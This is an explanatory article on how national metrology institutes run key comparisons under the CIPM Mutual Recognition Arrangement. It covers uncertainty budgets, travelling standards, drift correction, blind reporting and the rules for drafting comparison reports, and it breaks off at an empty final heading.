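# Key Comparisons and Degrees of Equivalence under the CIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement

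## Why national measurement institutes compare their standards

The CIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement is an agreement among national metrology institutes, the bodies responsible for their countries' measurement standards. Examples are NIST in the United States, NPL in the United Kingdom and PTB in Germany. The International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM, from its French name) drafted the agreement, and institute directors began signing it in Paris on 14 October 1999. Participating institutes measure the same objects, publish how far each result is from a common reference value, and accept one another's calibration certificates on that basis. An institute's degree of equivalence is its published deviation from the reference value, together with the uncertainty of that deviation.

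A company in Germany might have PTB calibrate a one-kilogram steel weight, then sell the weight with PTB's certificate to a drug manufacturer in Brazil. The manufacturer uses it to check the scales on which it measures out active ingredients. When Brazil's medicines regulator inspects the plant, it finds a certificate from a foreign institute over which Brazil has no authority. The regulator can accept the certificate or demand a second calibration in Brazil, which takes time and money and adds nothing if PTB measured well. To accept the certificate, the regulator needs some reason to believe that a kilogram at PTB in Braunschweig matches a kilogram at Brazil's institute, INMETRO, in Rio de Janeiro.

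### What the certificate states

To calibrate a weight or an instrument is to compare it with a standard of known value and record the relation between the two. PTB's certificate might give the mass of the weight as 1 kg plus 0.120 mg, with an expanded uncertainty of 0.030 mg. (These numbers, and the others in this example, are invented but realistic.)

The measurand, the quantity that the certificate describes, needs a fuller specification than "the mass of the weight". A kilogram of steel displaces about 125 cubic centimetres of air, whose buoyancy makes the weight seem about 150 mg lighter on a balance than it would in a vacuum. The specification therefore has to state whether the value includes a buoyancy correction. It also has to state how to clean the weight beforehand, because a film of moisture or grease adds mass. Two institutes that interpret the specification differently can report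 different values even if both measure perfectly.

Then there is the uncertainty. A result without one has no meaning, as Salzenstein, Wu and Pavlyuchenko (2025), in *The Critical Role of International Comparisons in Global Metrology System*, put it, because nobody can tell whether the value meets a tolerance. Institutes work it out by common rules, the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, which first appeared in 1993. Each source of doubt gets a standard uncertainty, written u, which is the spread of the value as one standard deviation. Suppose that PTB's repeated weighings leave a standard uncertainty of 0.005 mg, that the value of PTB's own reference standard contributes 0.010 mg, and that the buoyancy correction contributes another 0.010 mg. If the three are independent, they combine as the root of the sum of squares:

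u = √(0.005² + 0.010² + 0.010²) mg = 0.015 mg

Doubling this gives the expanded uncertainty, U = 0.030 mg. PTB is about 95 % confident that the weight exceeds one kilogram by between 0.090 mg and 0.150 mg. The 0.005 mg component came from the statistics of repeated readings, which the *Guide* calls a Type A evaluation. The other two came from Type B evaluations, in which staff estimated them from earlier certificates, instrument specifications and knowledge of the physics.

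Metrologists gave PTB's reference standard its value by comparing it with a better standard, which had been compared with a better one still, and each step added some uncertainty. Traceability means an unbroken chain of such comparisons back to the definition of the unit in the International System of Units (the SI). For more than a century, the chain for mass ended at the international prototype of the kilogram, a metal cylinder kept near Paris by the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM). Since a decision made in 2018, as BIPM explains, constants of nature define all the SI units. The kilogram now follows from the Planck constant, so there is no longer a defining object to weigh other masses against.

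An institute at the top of the chain therefore has to realise the unit by building an experiment that produces a known mass from the unit's definition. Salzenstein and colleagues list three such experiments: the Kibble balance and the joule balance, which both relate weight to electrical measurements, and the X-ray crystal density method, which in effect counts the atoms in a silicon sphere. These experiments are difficult, and their results can disagree.

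### The error that repetition cannot find

One of our two institutes might calibrate the steel weight against a platinum-iridium standard, which is much denser. The steel displaces about 78 cubic centimetres more air, so staff must correct the comparison by about 94 mg. They calculate this correction from the density of the air, which they determine partly from a barometer reading. If the barometer reads low by half a hectopascal, about one part in two thousand, the correction will be 0.047 mg too small in every weighing. Repeating the weighing a thousand times can nearly eliminate the effect of random scatter, but it does not reduce this error.

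The uncertainty budget does not reveal the fault either. Its 0.010 mg entry for buoyancy was valid only if the barometer worked. A budget covers only the effects that the institute's staff thought of, at the size they believed those effects to have. An institute therefore cannot find this kind of fault just by taking more care or by checking its own records more closely.

Another institute's measurement can expose such an error. Suppose INMETRO measures the same weight and finds 1 kg plus 0.170 mg, also with U = 0.030 mg, which is 0.050 mg from PTB's result. For two independent results with u = 0.015 mg each, the difference has a standard uncertainty of about 0.021 mg, or 0.042 mg expanded, so a gap of 0.030 mg would be normal. A gap of 0.050 mg suggests that at least one of the uncertainty budgets is incomplete, but not which one. PTB's records look as clean as INMETRO's, so results from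 other institutes, preferably using different equipment, are needed to narrow down the source of the discrepancy.

Salzenstein and colleagues name the checking of claimed uncertainties as a central purpose of international comparisons. But if every participant calculates air density from the same faulty formula, their results will all be wrong even though they agree. A comparison tests whether institutes are consistent with each other, and it shows how close they are to the true SI value only to the extent that their methods are independent. CIPM's *Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates* (1999) reflects this limit by describing the reference value of a comparison as normally a close approximation to the SI value and allowing that a single participant's result might be closer still.

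Salzenstein and colleagues trace the comparison of national standards back to 1889, when BIPM reported how far each national copy of the metre and the kilogram differed from the international prototypes. In 1910 the institutes of Britain, Germany, France and the United States compared their standards of electrical resistance and voltage. The 1999 arrangement turned this scientific practice into a permanent system with fixed procedures and a public database, at a time when regulators and accreditors wanted a documented basis for accepting foreign certificates.

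### The bodies that run the scheme

The arrangement has its roots in the Metre Convention, a treaty of 1875. Article 3 of the treaty, reproduced in BIPM's *28th meeting of the CGPM* (2026), puts BIPM under the direction of the CIPM, and the CIPM under a General Conference of the member governments. The General Conference is the supreme authority and meets every four to six years, most recently at Versailles in October 2026. The CIPM is a committee of experts, which had 18 members in March 2026 according to the minutes of CIPM's *Session I of the 115th meeting* (2026). BIPM is the permanent organisation, with laboratories and offices at Sèvres outside Paris, and it coordinates the arrangement from day to day.

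The CIPM's ten Consultative Committees make the technical decisions. Each is an expert committee for a single field, such as mass, length or chemistry. The committees choose the key comparisons, which test the principal techniques of a field, and approve the results.

Regional metrology organisations are associations of institutes that extend the comparisons to many more participants and review their members' claims. Six appear in BIPM's database: AFRIMETS for Africa, APMP for Asia and the Pacific, COOMET for a Euro-Asian group, EURAMET for Europe, GULFMET for the Gulf states and SIM for the Americas. The JCRB, a joint committee of these organisations and BIPM, coordinates the regions and is responsible for the list of recognised capabilities. The Director of BIPM chairs the committee, which works by consensus.

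Many countries also divide the work among several institutes of their own. If the national institute does not cover a field, the authorities can name a designated institute for it. Denmark uses its technical university for ionising radiation, for instance, and Italy uses a national research agency.

### What a signatory accepts, and what it does not

The CIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement has two parts. Under part one, participating institutes recognise the degrees of equivalence of each other's national standards, established by key comparisons. Under part two, they recognise the validity of each other's calibration and measurement certificates for the quantities and ranges listed in the key comparison database. An institute may sign up to part one only.

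Part two matters more for the weight in Brazil. INMETRO accepts PTB's certificate if the database lists a matching calibration and measurement capability for PTB. Such a capability is a published, peer-reviewed claim of what an institute can measure, over what range and with what uncertainty. An institute may print a logo on a certificate to show customers that it has this backing. BIPM's *Use of the CIPM MRA logo* describes the logo as voluntary and links its use to the fields in which the institute has published capabilities.

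CIPM rested this recognition on three supports:

- **Key comparisons**, which give a number for how well the national standards agree.
- **A way of assuring quality** in each institute's daily work. The institute can run a quality system to an international standard and have an accreditation body assess it, or it can choose another way, with no outside assessor. On either route it submits its claimed capabilities to its regional organisation for review, and the reviewers may ask to visit the laboratory. The 1999 text refers to ISO Guide 25. The summary by Ireland's standards body, NSAI's *The essential points of the BIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement (MRA)*, names the later ISO 17025 in its place.
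- **Supplementary comparisons**, for needs that the key comparisons leave uncovered. They can be very small. In November 2026 the database gained the final report of one between two institutes, those of Austria and Slovakia, on mass standards of 20 kg.

Key comparisons and quality systems cover each other's weaknesses. A key comparison shows how well an institute measured one object on one occasion, probably with its best staff. The quality system is meant to ensure that routine customer calibrations are done equally well. But an institute can follow its quality system perfectly while using a faulty barometer, and only a comparison is likely to reveal the fault.

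The arrangement's exclusions matter just as much to the regulator in Brazil. It is a technical arrangement among institute directors, not a treaty, and CIPM stated in the text that signing creates no legally enforceable rights or duties under national law or between states. It covers the signatory institutes and the designated institutes they represent, and does not necessarily extend to other agencies in the same country. INMETRO signed it, but Brazil's medicines regulator did not and can still refuse PTB's certificate. The institute that made a measurement is solely responsible for it. If PTB's value is wrong, INMETRO is not responsible for having recognised it, and neither CIPM nor BIPM guarantees the uncertainty that PTB declared. An institute can leave the arrangement on six months' notice.

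The regulator can look up PTB's capability for one-kilogram weights and the comparisons that support it, and it knows that other institutes have reviewed the claim. The drafters expected governments to base binding agreements on this kind of evidence. In a report to the World Trade Organization, BIPM (2026) presents the arrangement as support for Article 6 of the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which concerns the recognition of other countries' testing and certification.

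The far more numerous certificates of commercial calibration laboratories rest on the same foundation. Accreditation bodies recognise these certificates across borders under separate agreements, which the Global Accreditation Cooperation has overseen since January 2026. CIPM pointed out that these agreements are only as good as the national standards they depend on. The scheme therefore matters more in practice than its legal status suggests. According to an article in e-medida, a Spanish metrology journal, directors' signatures do not bind governments, but the database has become the essential reference for what an institute can calibrate.

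### The size of the scheme

In June 2026 BIPM counted institutes from more than 100 countries in the arrangement, representing about 98 % of the world's economic output and 85 % of its population. The Metre Convention then had 67 Member States and 35 Associates. Associates may also join the arrangement, through their regional organisation. Two Associates have since become Member States, Peru on 11 August (BIPM, 2026) and Azerbaijan on 17 August (BIPM, *L'Azerbaïdjan devient État Membre*, 2026). The newest signatory appears to be the Dominican Republic's institute, which joined on 27 July 2026 (BIPM, *La République dominicaine adhère au CIPM MRA*, 2026).

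The database itself, on the front page of BIPM's *Calibration and Measurement Capabilities*, showed these totals around 10 November 2026:

| Entry | Number |
|---|---|
| Participating institutes and organisations | 262 |
| Key comparisons | 1,290 |
| Supplementary comparisons | 786 |
| Calibration and measurement capabilities | 26,448 |

More than half of the participants are designated institutes. An earlier count in BIPM's *CIPM MRA participants* listed 98 national institutes, 156 designated institutes and 4 international organisations, 258 in total.

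The last three lines of the table show about 13 published capabilities for every comparison of either sort, and the comparisons include old ones and some with only two participants. A single comparison therefore has to support claims about much more than the object the institutes measured. For many of the capabilities, the regulator is relying on quality systems and reviewers' judgement as well as on measured agreement.

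## Travelling standards and the routes they follow

Institutes can compare their measurements only if they all measure the same thing. They use a travelling standard, which official texts also call a transfer standard. It may be a block of metal, an electronic instrument or a bottle of powder. The pilot institute, which organises the comparison, circulates it among them and collects the results.

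If two institutes disagree, either one of them measured badly or the object changed between the two measurements. The pilot therefore needs an object that stays stable for months and withstands couriers, customs and repeated handling. The object's own noise must also be smaller than the errors the pilot hopes to find, or it will hide real differences between institutes. In the steel-weight example, the faulty barometer caused an error of about 0.05 mg, which the comparison could not have exposed if the weight's mass had wandered by 0.1 mg.

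### Three examples

A gauge block is a rectangular piece of steel, tungsten carbide or ceramic whose length is the distance between its two flat, parallel end faces. It needs no power and fits in a small case. It also reveals differences in how well institutes measure temperature. Steel expands by about 11 parts per million per kelvin, so a thermometer error of 0.01 K shifts the measured length of a 500 mm block by about 55 nanometres. Staff press the end faces onto a flat plate or touch them with probes, which can scratch them and alter the result.

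A Zener voltage standard uses a semiconductor diode to supply a steady 10 V or 1.018 V. It must stay powered throughout the journey, so battery life limits how long the shipment can take. *Comparison of 1.018 V and 10 V DC Voltage References* (Solve, 2018) describes how BIPM keeps the standards powered. An extra battery supports the internal one and, for long distances, a larger supply can run two Zeners for up to 14 days.

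The output of a Zener also depends on air pressure and on its internal temperature. The participant reports raw readings together with both quantities, and BIPM corrects every reading with the same formula:

U₀ = Uₘ × [1 − C_T (Tₘ − T₀) − C_P (Pₘ − P₀)]

Here Uₘ is the measured voltage and U₀ the corrected one. Tₘ is the resistance of a built-in temperature sensor, Pₘ is the air pressure, T₀ and P₀ are their reference values, and C_T and C_P are coefficients that BIPM determined for each instrument. The correction can exceed the differences under study. *Bilateral Comparison of 1.018 V and 10 V Standards*, by Solve, Chayramy and colleagues, reports a pressure difference of 26 hPa between BIPM and INRIM, the Italian institute, when they compared voltages in late 2023. One of the Zeners changes by about 19 nanovolts per hPa, so the pressure difference alone changed its output by about 0.5 microvolts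 (µV) between Sèvres and Turin. The standard uncertainty of the whole comparison was 0.19 µV.

Chemical analysis usually destroys the sample, so institutes cannot pass one sample from lab to lab. BIPM's *CIPM MRA Comparison reports* lists, for example, a 2026 report on cadmium and lead in cacao powder. For this kind of comparison, the pilot normally blends one large batch, bottles it and sends some bottles to each participant. The pilot analyses a selection of the bottles to check that they are alike. If the cadmium content varies by 0.5 % from bottle to bottle, a result from a single bottle cannot test an institute's measurement to much better than 0.5 %. The pilot also keeps some bottles and analyses them later to check whether the contents have changed.

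### One object round a ring

On the simplest route, the pilot measures the object, each participant in turn measures it and sends it to the next, and the last returns it to the pilot for a final measurement. This needs only one object and little work from the pilot, but the total time grows with the number of participants. Bellelli, Villiesid Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Gauge Block by Mechanical Comparison*, report on six steel blocks that went to 16 institutes, nearly all in the Americas. Each institute had four weeks to measure and ship the blocks, so the circuit would have taken about 15 months. It ran from the first measurements in January 2020 to the pilot's last check in January 2024. The pandemic closed laboratories, and the blocks met long customs delays in Brazil and Peru and on the way from Ecuador to Colombia.

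The travelling standard could also be damaged at any stop, which would affect every institute later in the ring. If nobody notices the damage, it may be discovered only when the standard returns to the pilot.

The current CIPM guidelines (2021) limit the length of the ring for these reasons. When a standard passes from one institute to the next, a Consultative Committee should typically admit no more than three institutes from each regional organisation. Circulation should take no more than eighteen months except in unusual circumstances. Three institutes from each of the six regions would make 18 participants, or one a month. Other institutes can take part in a regional comparison, which the organisers link to the worldwide one.

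### Correcting for drift

A travelling standard can change even if no one mishandles it. Hardened steel, for instance, keeps changing length very slowly for years. The pilot laboratory finds the total change by measuring the standard before and after the circulation.

Suppose the pilot reads 0 at the start and 6 units after 12 months. If the object drifted steadily, it moved by 0.5 units a month. An institute that measured at month 4 found the object 2 units higher than it was at the start, so the pilot subtracts 2 from its result. If the institute read 5, its corrected value is 3. Another institute that also read 5, but at month 10, gets a corrected value of 0. In general, for pilot readings p₀ and p₁ taken a time T apart, and an institute that reads y at time t,

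corrected value = y − (p₁ − p₀) × t/T

The pilot's readings are themselves uncertain. A constant error in the pilot's equipment does no harm, since it is present in both readings and cancels in the difference. Random scatter does not cancel. If each reading has a random standard uncertainty of 0.6 units, their difference has √2 × 0.6 = 0.85, and the drift rate has 0.85/12 = 0.07 units per month. The uncertainty of the correction then grows with the time since the start:

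| | Measured at month 4 | Measured at month 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | 2 | 5 |
| Standard uncertainty of the correction | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| Institute's own standard uncertainty | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Combined (root sum of squares) | 0.57 | 0.87 |

When the pilot compares two institutes that measured a month apart, it corrects both results using the same estimated drift rate, so the errors in the corrections are correlated. Uncertainty in the rate therefore contributes only 0.07 units to the uncertainty of the difference.

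This calculation assumes linear drift, which two pilot readings cannot confirm. If a courier dropped the object in month 8 and its value jumped by 6 units, the right correction at month 4 was 0. A cautious pilot might allow for any correction between 0 and 4, with all values equally likely. That adds a standard uncertainty of 2/√3 = 1.15 and raises the month-4 total from 0.57 to 1.29, although the institute did nothing wrong. Another pilot reading at month 6 would help considerably, since a value near 3 would suggest steady drift and a value near 0 or 6 would suggest a jump. For the current worldwide gauge block comparison, the Consultative Committee for Length requires the pilot to refer any non-linear drift to the committee (CCL, 2022).

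### Twenty gauge blocks in Asia and the Pacific

*Gauge blocks by interferometry* (Kang, Hirai and colleagues, 2026) describes a ring of 11 institutes in which the Korean institute, KRISS, dealt with both drift and damage. The package held 18 short blocks of up to 100 mm and two long steel blocks of 400 mm and 500 mm. It left in February 2020 and returned 20 months later, in October 2021, instead of in April as KRISS had expected. The pandemic forced KRISS to reorder the route, and Singapore's institute withdrew. The ATA carnet, a customs document that lets goods enter a country temporarily without duty, was also not used properly between Hong Kong and Malaysia, so the blocks had to travel on without it. They reached Malaysia on 25 January 2021 but did not arrive in Indonesia until 16 June.

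The first institute on the route, Thailand's NIMT, reported accidental damage to the measuring faces of the 400 mm block. KRISS then sent the participants an additional document and kept the block in the comparison.

KRISS had not tested the blocks thoroughly for stability beforehand, because it had no means of replacing any that drifted. Instead, it measured them before and after the circulation, fitted a straight line for each block, and counted the drift as significant if the slope exceeded its expanded uncertainty. None of the short blocks drifted significantly, although for most of them the test could not have detected a drift below about 9 nm a year. Both long blocks did, with the 400 mm block shrinking by 39 nm a year and the 500 mm block by 49 nm. The international standard for gauge blocks allows about three times as much drift, but at 49 nm a year the 500 mm block shrank by about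 74 nm between reaching Thailand and reaching the last participant, in Taiwan.

The two blocks shrank at almost the same rate relative to their lengths, about 0.1 nm a year per millimetre. This suggests that slow change in the steel, rather than the damaged faces, caused the shrinkage, although the slopes are too uncertain to be sure. KRISS also measured both long blocks with a second instrument before and after the circulation, which guards against mistaking a change in the interferometer for a change in the blocks.

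Kang and colleagues kept the long blocks because length metrologists have an established way of analysing comparisons with drifting blocks. An earlier European report, *Measurements of gauge blocks by interferometry* (2016), also calculates reference values separately for blocks with significant drift.

### Routes with shorter trips

The pilot can call the object back for checks between visits instead of waiting until the end. The Consultative Committee for Electricity and Magnetism (CCEM, 2017) describes a multiple loop, in which the object returns after every few institutes, and a star, in which it returns after each one. An unnoticed jump can then spoil only the results since the last check, but the extra checks mean more shipping and more work for the pilot. For ten institutes, a ring takes 11 shipments and a star takes 20. If the pilot needs as long for each check as a participant needs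 for its measurement, the star lasts about twice as long. A multiple loop is a compromise. The European gauge block comparison that NPL is piloting uses loops, but EURAMET had to replan the second one because of the carnet (EURAMET, 2025).

The pilot can also send a separate object to each participant, as it does with bottles of cacao powder. Everyone can then measure at the same time, and a broken bottle affects only one institute. But differences between the objects add to the uncertainty of every result. If measurement does not destroy the objects, the pilot can reduce this uncertainty by measuring each one before sending it and after it returns.

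Each participant can instead measure an object of its own and send it to the pilot, which compares all the objects side by side, as BIPM does with kilogram standards. The pilot's constant errors cancel because they affect every object equally. The scatter of the pilot's measurements remains, as does any change in an object during transit.

BIPM's continuing comparisons have no end date, and BIPM runs them with one institute at a time. In the Zener comparisons, BIPM uses its own value as the reference value, so an institute does not have to wait for others to finish. BIPM takes at least five series of measurements before the Zeners leave and five after they return. It pays for the outward shipment, and the institute pays for the return.

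The comparison with INRIM took about two months and shows how much uncertainty the travelling standards can add. Solve and colleagues fitted a straight line to the BIPM readings to estimate the value on 1 December 2023, the mean date of INRIM's measurements. INRIM's result differed from that value by 0.01 µV for one Zener and by −0.37 µV for the other. Ideal Zeners would have given the same difference, since the same two laboratories measured both. The mean difference was −0.18 µV, with a standard uncertainty of 0.13 µV when calculated from the known noise and 0.19 µV when calculated from the gap between the two results. BIPM's protocol prescribes the larger figure in such a case. The BIPM readings before and after the trip gave no clear sign that transport had harmed either instrument, and a spread estimated from only two Zeners is very uncertain.

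Apart from the noise in the readings, the institutes' own equipment contributed only about 0.02 µV. Both used Josephson standards, superconducting circuits that produce a voltage fixed by a microwave frequency and constants of nature. An error of 0.1 µV at INRIM could easily have gone unnoticed, and more readings would not have helped much, because a Zener has slow noise that averaging does not remove. For a finer test, BIPM compares Josephson standards directly at the other institute, without Zeners, as it has done since 1991.

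### What the protocol fixes

The pilot writes a technical protocol before the circulation starts. The protocol describes the object and the quantity to measure, and covers handling, checks on arrival, the timetable and the form of the results. It lists the main sources of uncertainty that each participant must evaluate. For a worldwide key comparison, it includes the proposed method for calculating the reference value. It also states which published capabilities the results can support, or "how far the light shines" in CIPM's phrase.

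The organisers must also agree in advance what to do if the object fails or an institute falls behind. CCEM advises an institute with broken equipment to send the object on by the planned date and ask for a new turn at the end. Participants inspect the object when it arrives and report any damage to the pilot. These reports matter later because failure of the travelling standard is one of the few grounds for withdrawing results.

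The protocol does not normally tell an institute how to realise its own standard. Under CIPM's guidelines, the purpose is to compare the standards as each institute realises them, without requiring identical conditions. KRISS allowed only interferometry for the short blocks, but for the long ones each institute used whichever of its methods had the smallest uncertainty, whether that was interferometry, a laser-based measuring machine or mechanical comparison with its own reference blocks. If one method had been prescribed, the comparison could have missed an error shared by all the institutes, such as one caused by a faulty formula for air density.

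Every participant has to measure the same quantity. Bellelli and colleagues defined the length as the one at the centre of the measuring face, and had every participant correct for temperature using the manufacturer's expansion coefficient.

### Key comparisons, supplementary comparisons and pilot studies

A Consultative Committee organises the worldwide key comparisons itself or leaves them to the BIPM. Normally, only the committee's member laboratories take part. These comparisons produce a reference value, and regional key comparisons link to that value without changing it.

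Regional organisations run most of the supplementary comparisons, which fill the gaps between key comparisons. For example, the Asia-Pacific comparison of gauge blocks was a key comparison and tested interferometry, at least on the short blocks, while the one in the Americas was supplementary and tested mechanical comparison against a reference block. CIPM does not regard supplementary comparisons as second-class. They can support capability claims once the final report is in the database, though the report need not include degrees of equivalence.

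A pilot study is a trial or training exercise that institutes use to find out whether a new kind of measurement or instrument is ready for a proper comparison. Before an Asia-Pacific Zener comparison, the Korean and Japanese institutes ran a trial in 2007 to study how the instruments settled after transport and how much uncertainty the journey added, according to the APMP protocol. An institute that has never taken part in a comparison can also join one in pilot-study mode to see how well it does, but its result does not count towards the reference value and its name does not appear in the database.

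CIPM's guidelines do not normally accept a pilot study alone as support for a capability claim. They give no explicit reason, but it may be that pilot studies have looser rules. In electricity and magnetism, nobody has to approve or register a pilot study's protocol. Participants in a key or supplementary comparison generally cannot withdraw a poor result, but whether they can in a pilot study depends on the practice of the committee or region. If institutes could decide afterwards whether a result counted, they would be tempted to put forward only the good ones. According to Lewis and Eves (2022), in *Running of MRA comparisons in length metrology*, the length committee no longer allows one way of doing this, reclassifying a pilot study as a supplementary comparison, though a pilot study can still support a claim in unusual cases.

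## Reporting results blind, and the two drafts of a report

After measuring the travelling standard, an institute reports its result to the pilot without knowing what the other participants found. The pilot shows participants each other's results only when all have reported, and after that they can change very little. CIPM sets the basic rules, and several Consultative Committees have added their own.

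The invented example of the steel weight shows how the rules work. Suppose PTB, INMETRO and eight other institutes measure the weight in a key comparison, and PTB has the faulty barometer. PTB finds 1 kg plus 0.120 mg, with an expanded uncertainty of 0.030 mg. The other nine all find values close to 1 kg plus 0.170 mg.

### From the laboratory to the pilot

PTB has to send the pilot its value, the standard uncertainty and a complete uncertainty budget within six weeks of the end of its measurement period. If the budget is missing, the pilot leaves the value out of the report. In electricity and magnetism, the pilot can have the CCEM working-group chair write to the director of an institute that is more than three months late. In the worst case, CCEM allows the institute to be excluded from the comparison, and the report then mentions the exclusion.

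PTB commits to an uncertainty as well as a value when it submits its budget. If PTB could choose its uncertainty after seeing the other results, it could state 0.060 mg instead of 0.030 mg and appear to agree with everyone.

Blind reporting prevents copying and also guards against a bias that can affect honest people. If PTB's staff knew that the others had found 0.170 mg, they would probably search hard for mistakes after getting 0.120 mg, but stop once they got 0.170 mg. Their results would drift towards the expected value, and agreement among the institutes would no longer be good evidence that any of them had measured well.

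A rule of the length committee, reproduced by Lewis and Eves, lets a participant change its submitted value or uncertainty as long as the participants are still blind to one another's results. The pilot must tell all of them about the request, and each must confirm that no communication has compromised the blindness. A participant may also repeat the measurement, but only in exceptional cases such as equipment failure.

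### Asking for a check without giving the answer

When the pilot examines the complete set, PTB's value stands out. The pilot asks PTB to check for numerical errors, without saying how large the anomaly is or whether the value is too high or too low. If PTB had misplaced a decimal point, it would probably find the mistake and could correct it. But its arithmetic is right, and the faulty barometer is not a numerical error, so the result stands.

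If the pilot had told PTB that its value was 0.050 mg too low, staff could have searched only for corrections that raised the value, and stopped when they had found enough of them. Even from the bare request, PTB can infer that something looks wrong. With repeated requests, an institute could raise its value slightly, see whether the pilot asked again, and gradually move closer to the other institutes' values. The length committee therefore forbids multiple corrections. According to Lewis and Eves, the check exists to remove blunders and should not give institutes repeated chances to guess the correct value.

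Committees differ on when the pilot should ask an institute to check an anomalous result. In electricity and magnetism, the pilot looks for anomalies once it has the complete set of results. The length committee wants the pilot to contact the institute immediately, while the travelling standard is still circulating. *Guide to preparation of Key Comparison Reports in Dimensional Metrology* (Lewis and Coveney, 2020) gives the institute four weeks to check its result, and notes that the institute may have a problem with its calibration service that also affects customers. If PTB had measured in the second month of an 18-month circulation, an early request might have spared its customers more than a year of faulty certificates.

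However, the early request gives away more information. In the second month, the pilot has little except its own value to compare with PTB's, so PTB can guess that the two disagree. Early requests also give institutes unequal time to find and correct a mistake. Those at the start of the ring may have a year or more, while those at the end may have almost none before the pilot circulates the results.

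### Draft A, Draft B and the Final Report

The pilot writes the report, which goes through three stages:

| | Who may see it | What may still change | Who has to approve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft A | Participants only | Copying and typing errors; a measured value only if the travelling standard failed or something else invalidated the comparison, and all participants agree | All participants |
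| Draft B | The Consultative Committee; participants may present the measured values in public | Points that the committee's reviewers raise | The committee, or a working group acting for it |
| Final Report | Everyone, through the database | A participant can obtain a new result only in a new comparison | Approval of Draft B makes it final |

In Draft A, participants see everyone's results with names attached for the first time. The draft contains a proposed reference value, normally calculated by the method in the protocol. Possolo (2021), in *CIPM MRA-G-11 v1.2*, argues instead for choosing the method after the results are in. Participants can go through several versions before they all agree. Until then, an institute may not use the results to support its published capabilities.

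In length metrology, the first version can be a bare spreadsheet of the submitted data. Once the pilot has sent it out, institutes can freely correct only obvious slips, such as entering an expanded uncertainty of 0.030 mg in the column for the standard uncertainty, which should read 0.015 mg. The pilot may also let an institute correct a larger calculation mistake if redoing the calculation gives a good result without a new measurement. The report must describe the correction, and the institute must investigate whether the same mistake affected past reports to customers.

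In gas analysis, by contrast, the whole working group of the Consultative Committee for Amount of Substance (CCQM) discusses Draft A, including members who did not take part in the comparison. The group appraises the results at a first meeting, before anyone determines the reference value. Two experts who did not take part then review Draft B. Discussing Draft A with non-participants brings in outside criticism earlier than CIPM's scheme does, but more people see the results before they are final.

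The length committee also assigns two reviewers to each report. In 2009 it noted that several Consultative Committees had sent the database reports that contained errors, and it asked pilots to arrange independent reviews.

The reference value and the degrees of equivalence stay confidential until the committee approves Draft B. The pilot then uploads the Final Report to the database. For supplementary comparisons, the regional organisation normally approves Draft B, and the Consultative Committee's working group has six weeks to comment. Comparison reports also used to appear in a supplement to the journal *Metrologia*. Since 1 December 2025, BIPM has published new ones on its own website.

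### Why a bad result has to stay

PTB learns from Draft A that its value is 0.050 mg below the others. Its staff trace the problem to the barometer, recalculate, and get 0.167 mg. They can neither replace the old value nor withdraw it. CIPM allows an institute to withdraw a discrepant result only for a reason not attributable to the laboratory's performance, and the laboratory is responsible for its barometer. If a courier had dropped the weight on the way to PTB, the participants could have agreed to remove the result.

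Without this rule, readers could learn little from the published record about whether institutes state realistic uncertainties. An institute that does should find about one result in 20 outside its 95 % interval. If its true uncertainty is twice what it states, about one in three will fall outside, neglecting the uncertainty of the reference value. Readers can tell the two institutes apart only by counting such results, and if both could withdraw them, their records would look equally good.

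PTB may instead ask for a later bilateral comparison with the pilot or another participant. CIPM treats this as a separate comparison, which should follow the first as soon as possible. In electricity and magnetism, it gets a related code, so CCEM-K8.1 is a follow-up to CCEM-K8. The new comparison lets PTB show that it has fixed the problem, but the evidence of the original problem remains.

The second test is less blind than the first, since PTB now knows the size and sign of its earlier error. CCEM notes that the partner is often the original pilot, because it has easy access to the travelling standards. If the pilot sends the same weight again, PTB can probably work out the expected value from the first report, so a different weight would make a better test.

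### The photometry committee's extra steps

The Consultative Committee for Photometry and Radiometry, which deals with measuring light, tries to settle as much as possible before anyone sees the results. CCPR (2019) prescribes four steps before Draft A, some of which can run at the same time.

**Checking the copied data.** Within two months, the pilot sends each institute the values it received from that institute. The institute then has three weeks to report any clerical errors.

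The pilot sends everyone's uncertainty budgets, without the measured values, to all participants. They have six weeks to ask questions, such as why an institute's uncertainty is unusually small or why a component like barometer error is missing, which the pilot passes on anonymously. An institute may then revise its budget, but only if the overall uncertainty increases, and an appendix to the report records the change. This restriction prevents an institute from reducing its uncertainty after reading the other budgets, either to look more competent or to gain more influence on the reference value.

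**Reviewing the "Relative Data".** These let an institute look for inconsistencies in its measurements without learning how it compares with the pilot. Suppose that two institutes each measure three light detectors that the pilot has also measured. For each detector, the pilot divides the institute's value by its own. It then divides the three ratios by their mean:

| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 |
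|---|---|---|---|
| Institute X, ratio to pilot | 1.010 | 1.010 | 1.040 |
| Institute Y, ratio to pilot | 1.111 | 1.111 | 1.144 |
| Relative Data for either institute | 0.990 | 0.990 | 1.020 |

Both institutes can see that detector 3 is out of line, but they cannot see that Y's values are 10 % higher than X's, because dividing by the mean removes any factor common to all three detectors. In CCPR's own example, one of three detectors looks anomalous at a wavelength of 900 nm. The institute can correct its result if it finds an error, or ask for that detector's data to be removed if it suspects the detector.

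The method cannot find an error that affects every object in the same way, as the error from PTB's barometer would have done if PTB had measured three similar weights. If the pilot sees an anomaly that the Relative Data do not show, it may send a warning to all participants without saying whom it concerns. This protects blindness better than CIPM's private request does, but an institute with a fault is less likely to act on a warning sent to everyone.

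The pilot calculates a tentative reference value and sends the participants an anonymous list showing each result's deviation from it, divided by the expanded uncertainty of that deviation. If a ratio is greater than about 3, the participants can agree to leave that result out of the reference value before they know whose it is. PTB's ratio would be roughly 1.7, so its result would not count as an obvious outlier.

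After Draft A, the photometry committee's rules are stricter than CIPM's. An institute cannot correct its own errors for any reason, and it cannot withdraw a result it knows is wrong unless the committee grants an exception. The institute reports the error to the pilot, who describes it in an appendix and may leave the result out of the reference value.

### What the rules leave open

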